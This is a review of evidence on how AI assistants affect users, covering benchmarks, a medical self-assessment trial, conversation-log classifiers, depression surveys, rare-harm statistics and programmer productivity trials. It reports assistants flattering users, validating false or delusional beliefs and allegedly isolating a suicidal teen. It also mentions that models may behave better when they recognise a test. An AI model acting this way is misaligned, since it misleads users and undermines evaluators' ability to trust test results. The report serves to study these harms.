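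Nobody has checked any ImpactBench score against outcomes in real people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a metric for agency does not show that users become more autonomous. Their public website is easier to misread. It summarises each assistant in a "nutrition label", which gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B- for "Overall Impact" and an F for promoting learning. No child used the assistant in this research or was tested afterwards, so the F does not show that children learn little with it, although a parent could reasonably read it that way.

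### The Oxford study of medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares test scores with what people achieve. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers preregistered the trial's design and analysis plan, but added the tests without human users later.

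Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used assistants based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The fourth, a comparison group, could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice, until each group had given 600 responses.

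The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the human participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using an assistant chose the right level of care about as often as the comparison group, but the comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people with an assistant named one, about 47% of the comparison group did. The trial therefore provides no evidence that access to these assistants improved on what people already had at home.

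The conversations broke down in two places. First, the models often did not get the information they needed. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with a gallstones scenario who did not mention the severity, location or frequency of the pain. The models named a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, compared with over 90% when they had the whole scenario.

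Second, people often failed to use the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models' advice was also unreliable. When two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

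The study also measured predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a result that people care about. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people using it. The scores and results were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. MedQA may still be a good measure of medical knowledge. These models had enough knowledge for most of the scenarios, so differences in knowledge could not explain much of the difference in their users' results.

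Simulated patients were a slightly better guide to real people's accuracy, but only for choosing the level of care. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either every simulated patient chose correctly or none did. Among GPT-4o users, real people's accuracy was an estimated 33 percentage points higher in scenarios where every simulated patient chose correctly than in those where none did, with a margin of error of 25 points. For naming conditions, the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones for all three models.

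The participants were imagining an illness, so their accuracy is a proxy for what sick people would do, and the trial did not measure anyone's health. Its results are still much closer to health outcomes than most of the available evidence. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found ten studies of chatbots for symptom assessment and managing one's own care, which relied mostly on people's own accounts of their views and use.

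All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Star, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version. That could help with missing information, but not necessarily with users who overlook a correct suggestion. The 2026 triage tests described above used newer models but no human users, so they cannot show whether either problem has improved.

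### Why use benchmarks at all

Studies with people are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, four days before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By contrast, a developer can run ImpactBench's 4,854 conversations on a new model before releasing it. Running the same test on every version also reveals gradual changes that a series of A/B tests can miss. OpenAI could have used a fixed sycophancy test to compare HH with a version from a year earlier.

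Simulated users also let evaluators test dangerous situations without putting real people at risk. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers to an assistant they suspected would respond badly, but they can have a language model play the teenager.

Developers can also use a failed test to rule out a model or a particular use of it, even if a pass would not establish any benefit. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about respiratory illness. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. The study concludes that such models should not make emergency triage decisions by themselves, and no trial with patients is needed to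 support that conclusion. Similarly, OpenAI could have held back HH after a bad result on a sycophancy test without knowing how much harm the flattery would do.

A failure can still mislead if the test is faulty or unrealistic. On one ImpactBench set about intruding on users' planning, all ten assistants failed every test of avoiding undesirable behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric and the judge before blaming the assistants. The same caution applies to the τ-Bench tasks that assistants never completed with simulated users but completed 30.8% of the time with people.

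Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass covers only the situations in the test. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would with a real user. A six-turn conversation also cannot show whether someone who talks to an assistant every night for a year will come to depend on it.

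## Conversation records and reports of rare harm

Developers hold records of the real conversations that benchmarks try to imitate. These records show what people ask for without a script, and there are enough of them to include events too rare for most trials to detect. But they seldom show what the user did next, such as whether they sent a drafted message or saw a doctor.

### How researchers study chats they do not read

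Researchers sample conversations, remove names and other identifying details, and have a language model sort them into categories. They publish only totals. They work this way because no team could read millions of private conversations, and most users would object if one tried. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, can also find patterns that nobody listed in advance. It has a language model describe each conversation, groups similar descriptions, and has a model summarise each group without quoting anyone.

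Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, since someone who mentions their job, town and divorce may still be recognisable. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines a related risk by having language models predict people's demographics from their ChatGPT conversations.

To check a model's labels, researchers compare them with labels from people. They often report the result as kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

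κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a language model sorted 100 messages by whether the user was collaborating with the assistant or directing it. Kappa measures how well such labels agree, and is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.506 among the people and ranged from 0.199 to 0.395 between the model and the people's majority label, depending on the user's task. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.2 means the labels match 60% of the time. As with ImpactBench's experts, the people's disagreement with each other limits what this check can show.

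### What people ask for, and the time it saves

The best known study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming and self-expression were both fairly small shares. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

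Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support. Their topic labels show that people bring decisions to ChatGPT, but not that the decisions improve, because a conversation that leads someone to the wrong mortgage gets the same label as one that leads to the right one.

The labels are also broad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied OpenAI's 24 topics so that the results would be comparable. It notes that "Seeking Information" covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. The totals might not change even if ChatGPT's medical answers became much better or much worse.

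Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring an outcome by estimating how much time Claude saves. In *Estimating productivity gains*, Claude reads a conversation and estimates how long the task would have taken a person without AI. Anthropic compares this with the time the person and Claude took together. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, the company analysed 100,000 conversations and found that tasks that would take a person about 90 minutes were finished roughly 80% faster. Anthropic added that similar gains across the US economy could raise annual growth in labour productivity by as much as 1.8%.

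METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) expresses the same idea as a ratio:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with an assistant, the speedup is a factor of 5. If the user then spends another 30 minutes checking and correcting the result outside the chat, which the conversation record doesn't show, the task has taken 48 minutes and the factor is about 1.9.

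A language model estimates how long the task would have taken without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the model lacks context about the user's expertise and constraints. It tested the estimates on software engineering tasks, against people's estimates and tracked times, and calls their accuracy promising. This somewhat supports the estimates for software, but less so for a lesson plan or a legal letter. The method also assumes that the person would have done the task anyway, so it overstates the time saved when someone asks for a 20-page market analysis only because it now takes two minutes.

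### Emotional use of ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced its study of emotional use, it referred to nearly 40 million interactions. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the data more exactly in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* as roughly 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. They ran several classifiers on each conversation to check, for example, whether the user sought emotional support or whether the assistant called them by a pet name.

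The researchers compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, some more than twice as often. But even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The emotional conversations came largely from a small group, and a few people triggered a given classifier in over half of their conversations.

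OpenAI also surveyed users, and those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations that triggered the classifiers. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something real, although only around 400 people both answered the survey and chatted mostly in English.

Most of the heavy users tracked over time changed little, while a small number became more emotional in their chats and others less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant or something else, such as a bereavement or a new job, had caused these changes. They ran the trial with the MIT Media Lab partly for this reason.

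Long conversations create a further difficulty. When the researchers classified the trial's conversations, one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent. A conversation of 50 harmless messages then has a

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of a false flag. Talkative users would look more emotional even if they only ever discussed spreadsheets. Phang and colleagues recognised this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

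### Conversations that could disempower the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude. They call a person disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, or when their value judgments or actions do not fit their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over a personal decision.

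The team analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, confirming a delusion counts as severe reality distortion, while failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. In cases of reality distortion, the user usually asked Claude to validate a false belief, Claude did so, and the user built further on it. Claude rarely invented the belief itself.

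The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain.

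User ratings did not reveal much of this. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where the signs of harm often included the user's own regret. Users can therefore flag a harm they have noticed with a thumbs-down, but they may give a thumbs-up to a reply that has deceived them. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply, so the ratings do not prove that users preferred the disempowering one.

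Potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual and the paper does not attribute it to these models. As models improve, users may report fewer coding errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

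### Why rare categories fill up with errors

Even an accurate classifier can give a badly wrong picture of something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of real cases, then

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Take a million conversations, of which 0.1% are real cases, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

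| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are right.

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards:

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this recovers the true 0.1%. But if the analyst assumes a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate falls below zero. For rare categories, a tiny error in the assumed specificity affects the estimate more than a large error in the assumed sensitivity.

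This affects how far the figure of 0.076% can be trusted. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the classifier's specificity for severe reality distortion must have been at least about 99.92%. Even at 99.95%, false flags would make up 0.05% of all conversations, and about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. At 99.99%, only about one in eight would be wrong.

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers, but the check could not distinguish between these possibilities. One person assigned 350 severity ratings across seven categories, and the model matched 74% of them exactly and 96% to within one level. The sample deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This made it useful for testing whether the model recognises severe cases, but it provides little evidence of how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. The first screening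 also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

The paper warns against treating its rates as precise, and anyone citing them should repeat that warning. The eightfold gap between relationships and software is more reliable, because even considerable error would not erase it, unless the classifier is much more prone to false alarms when people discuss their feelings. People could check for mistakes by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. Privacy rules make this hard, so stronger privacy protection can leave researchers less certain about what is happening to users.

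### Do chatbots make people depressed, or do depressed people use chatbots?

Surveys can cover a person's life outside the chat. The largest one on depression, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026), covered 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025 and used a standard nine-question depression scale from 0 to 27. About one in ten respondents used AI at least daily.

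Among daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms after adjustment for characteristics such as age, income and education. On the symptom scale, they scored about one point higher than people who never used AI. Adjusting for social media use made little difference.

The same result could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone's mood. In a group of 10,000 people, for example, 2,600 might already be depressed. Of those, 12% might use a chatbot daily, perhaps because they are awake at 3 a.m. with nobody to talk to, compared with 9.5% of the others.

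| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 312 | 703 |
| Everyone else | 2,288 | 6,697 |

In this example, the odds of depression are 312/703 among daily users and 2,288/6,697 among everyone else. The odds are 30% higher for daily users even though chatbots caused none of the depression. Perlis and colleagues write that their data fit both this explanation and the idea that AI use causes depression. A third factor, such as losing a job, could also lead to both AI use and depression.

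Knowing why people use AI is not enough to show whether that use harms them. In a survey of Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had fewer symptoms. Those who used it for companionship had more, but so did those who used it for programming, and the link was slightly stronger for programming. Few people would conclude that using AI for programming causes depression, and the companionship result should be read with the same caution.

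Studies that follow people over time at least show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health.

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the JAMA survey, uses survey data from 2024 and early 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. In this method, called target trial emulation, researchers define the trial they would have liked to run and weight the people surveyed so that users and non-users resemble each other at the start. The study found that people who used AI at least several times a week later scored 0.18 points lower on the depression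 scale than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. In remarks quoted by HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the team says that earlier survey findings may have come from confounding, meaning differences that already existed between users and non-users.

This is better evidence about causation than the first survey, and it makes a large average effect on adults unlikely. But only 16.3% of the original participants returned for the follow-up. If people who became severely depressed tended not to return, the study would have missed them. The team also says it cannot exclude harm among vulnerable people.

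### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial in which nobody is seriously harmed can sound more reassuring than it should. If each participant independently has a probability p of suffering some harm, the chance that none of n participants suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if no events are observed among n people, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 participants who finished. Even if none of them had suffered a psychotic episode, a true rate of 0.3% (3/981) would still have been possible. Another 1,558 people enrolled but did not finish, and they would include anyone who left because they were becoming unwell.

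For an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.3% would be 3.6 million people, and one case in 10,000 would be 120,000. To rule out that lower rate, a study would need about 30,000 participants with no cases among them. In practice it would need many more, since psychosis and suicide also occur among people who have never used a chatbot.

By the same rule, people would have to check 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags before they could be confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of such conversations.

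In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably. This is expected when cases are rare, because even a small change in the rate of false flags can greatly change the count.

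These figures indicate how many people in trouble may be talking to ChatGPT, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT caused the trouble. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so many such conversations would take place however the assistant behaved. Much still depends on its behaviour, because even a small change in how it responds would reach over a million people at a dangerous moment.

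### Case reports, lawsuits and hospital notes

Individual cases can show details that totals leave out. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The logs make it plausible that the chatbot played a part, but nobody can say whether she would have become ill without it.

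Journalists have collected many more cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that such crises happen, but the reporters could only count people whose stories reached them, so the figures are a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate.

They also cannot show how many crises the assistant caused. The World Health Organization estimates the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 108,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year, or some 2,000 a week, even if the assistant had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to it on their last day. A collection of tragic cases would look much the same whether the assistant increased or reduced the number of deaths.

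Lawsuits can produce unusually detailed evidence. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of ChatGPT's behaviour could be accurate for different parts of a conversation that lasted for months. A court can examine all of it, whereas Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation. But families sue over the worst outcomes, so lawsuits don't show how common such conversations are or how often they end well.

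Hospital records depend less on who contacts a reporter or a lawyer. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians record chatbot use only if the patient brings it up or they ask about it. It could also be lower, because a person who is already delusional may work a chatbot into the delusion, as earlier patients did with radio and television. One-time surveys of both psychosis risk and chatbot use, such as *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux,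 2026), cannot show which came first either.

### What drug-safety monitoring would add

Medicine has long dealt with harms that are too rare for trials to detect reliably. In 1998 American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. In the trials before its approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Within a year, a national system for reporting suspected side effects had received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials suspended the vaccine's use.

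Those reports suggested a problem but could not prove the cause. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) then compared 429 infants who had had the blockage with 1,763 who had not. The risk was much higher in the two weeks after the first dose, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. Researchers could therefore measure a harm about as rare as one that would affect 120,000 users of a large assistant, because they had reports, knew who had been exposed and when, and had a comparison group.

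Only parts of such a system exist for AI assistants. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies heavily on press reports. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. As in the invented helpline example, these counts won't show whether anyone got help.

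Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because their servers record exactly which version each person used and when. With users' consent, independent researchers could link these records to hospital admissions. They would still face the same problem as the depression surveys. An infant's age determines when it is vaccinated, but a person may start talking to a chatbot all night because a crisis has already begun. If researchers then compared each user's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use, the chatbot would appear to have caused the crisis.

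New versions offer a way around this, since users do not choose when a developer releases them. OpenAI's flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025 reached people who were well and people close to a breakdown in the same two days. Linked records could show whether psychiatric emergencies among users rose while the update was live and fell after the rollback. A few days may be too short to detect any change, but if a developer introduced its next major update in stages, to randomly chosen groups, researchers could compare the groups for months, on a scale that no recruited trial could match.

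## Work output: trials and field data on access to an assistant

A trial with recruited volunteers is much smaller than a staged release to millions of users, but it can measure things that a developer's servers don't record, such as how long a job took and whether anyone used the finished work. Paid work suits such trials well because employers already count much of what their staff produce.

### How an access trial works

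Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 insurance clerks and measure each one's output. They then randomly select half of the clerks to get an assistant. A few months later, they measure everyone's output again and compare the two groups' averages. They keep clerks who never opened the assistant in their assigned group, because moving them would concentrate keen clerks in one group and reluctant clerks in the other, making the comparison unfair.

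The difference between the averages is the effect of offering access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose the offer raises output by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the clerks' output spreads around the average). If 80% of the clerks with the offer use an assistant, and 20% of the others find one for themselves, the offer changed what 60% of people did. The effect on those people, known as compliers, is

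0.06 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.10

standard deviations. This assumes that the offer affects output only by changing who uses an assistant, and that nobody avoids assistants because of the offer. It reveals nothing about clerks who would use one regardless or who never would. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the 0.06, because some of its own staff will ignore the assistant too. A clerk who is willing to try it cares more about the 0.10.

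Small effects need large trials. A common rule is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), and the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a trial to detect it four times out of five. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² / d², or roughly 16/d². A trial therefore needs about 180 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. The clerks' trial has to detect the diluted 0.06, which takes about 4,400 per group. With 1,000 in each, it would probably miss a real effect.

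### Keeping the two groups apart

Unlike patients in the comparison group of a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug, clerks in the comparison group of an assistant trial can open a free assistant on their phones. If 60% of the comparison group did so instead of 20%, the offer would have an effect of only 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02, given the same effect of 0.10 on compliers, and the trial would need 40,000 people per group. As assistants spread, access trials get harder to run even if the benefit stays the same.

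Some people who are offered an assistant don't use it, which can lower the average gain a trial measures. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of expected and realised gains, describes a trial at UCLA with 238 physicians. Two groups got AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a third worked as usual. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with one scribe, Nabla, and by 1.7% with the other, DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% of those with access never used theirs. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits and the comparison group had no scribe, it cut note-writing time by roughly 30% in the visits where physicians used it.

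Models also change while a trial is running. A year-long trial might cover three models, and its average result would not describe any one of them. Researchers can use one version throughout, but it may be obsolete by the time they publish. GPT-4o nearly was when the Oxford study of medical self-assessment appeared.

People who rely on an assistant every day may also refuse to join a trial, because they have the most to lose if they are randomly assigned to work without it. If they stay out, the trial's estimate can be accurate for its participants but far too low for everyone else.

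### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run into most of these problems. For its first trial of programmers, it recruited 16 people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the participants had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

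Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, job by job, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Everyone did some jobs with AI allowed and some without, so the researchers could compare programmers with themselves, which makes a trial with 16 people better able to detect an effect than the 16/d² rule suggests. Because the programmers listed the jobs in advance, they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

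The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The participants finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. They recorded their own hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
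| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

Programmers took about 19% longer to finish a job with AI than they would have without it, based on hours they logged themselves. Afterwards, they believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but chance had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, which Becker and colleagues corrected for using the programmers' forecasts. Compliance was good, with cheating in three of 54 screen recordings and no AI use in 16.4% of the jobs that allowed it. If those shares are typical, adjusting for non-compliance raises the estimated slowdown to roughly a quarter.

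The recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, which took up a larger share of the programmers' time with AI. They spent a smaller share writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on jobs they knew well, and several said the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge they themselves had built up over years. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. They warn against relying on any single one, because splitting the data leaves little in each subset.

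The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of a particular size. Its participants were also an unusual group, experts working on code they knew intimately. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the interval was again wide. An earlier trial gave hired freelancers the small, self-contained job of writing a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. These results can all be correct, because a newcomer to a small task has more to gain from a tool trained on code for thousands of web servers than a maintainer has on their own project.

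### The 2026 follow-up

The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of today's tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they distrust them.

Jobs with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

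However, more programmers had refused to take part because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some jobs that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. If AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of 100 equally long jobs and 50% on the other 40, the average saving is 23%. If programmers withhold from the trial 30 of the 40 jobs where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%, so the trial would find about half the true saving even though it assigned those jobs at random.

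Even among the jobs that people submitted, random assignment did not fully prevent bias, because some programmers were less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those jobs. Jobs had also become hard to time, because people worked on something else while an AI agent (an assistant that carries out a whole task by itself) was running.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the tasks and people missing from the data. It estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data overall, but it used assumptions chosen to favour large gains, and its author does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

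METR is considering several other designs. It could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop participants from choosing which jobs to submit, but would put off even more of those who rely on AI. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade them to work without it for a while. Setting everyone the same task would also help, but would lose the realism that made the first trial interesting.

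### Feeling faster

Asking people how much time they save is easier than running a trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected the value figures to be lower because people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs.

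METR doubts that even the answers about value are accurate. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample is also a weak guide to technical workers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

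Doctors seem to misjudge their time too. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, 86.5% of whom felt they now spent less time on documentation. Those physicians had not saved measurably more time than the rest. The scribes did help a little, since physicians who used them more spent slightly less time on notes.

Vendors' figures can be further off, partly because they measure something else. Microsoft advertised that DAX saved an average of five minutes per patient visit. In one American health system, documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient before DAX and 4.5 minutes with it. Saving five minutes there would have eliminated nearly all documentation time, so Microsoft must have counted more than documentation, or its customers were very different. Clinicians in that study also spent more time on records after hours, which suggests that some of the work was moved rather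 than saved.

Lobentanzer's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that the gap between expected and realised gains is "directionally consistent", with expectations always too high. In the Copilot trial with the web server, participants thought they had gained about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%. Some of his other examples, such as a sepsis alarm that performed worse in a new hospital than its maker had reported, concern a model's accuracy and not anyone's sense of time saved. It is safer to conclude that self-reports are unreliable in both directions and that no standard discount would correct them.

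Nobody has established why people misjudge how long their work takes. Some of METR's programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem to take less time. If so, they gained a real benefit that completion times don't measure.

### From written code to software that people use

Time saved on a task may not lead to more finished work. On most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and someone later packages many changes into a release. Writing code faster can just lengthen the queue for review.

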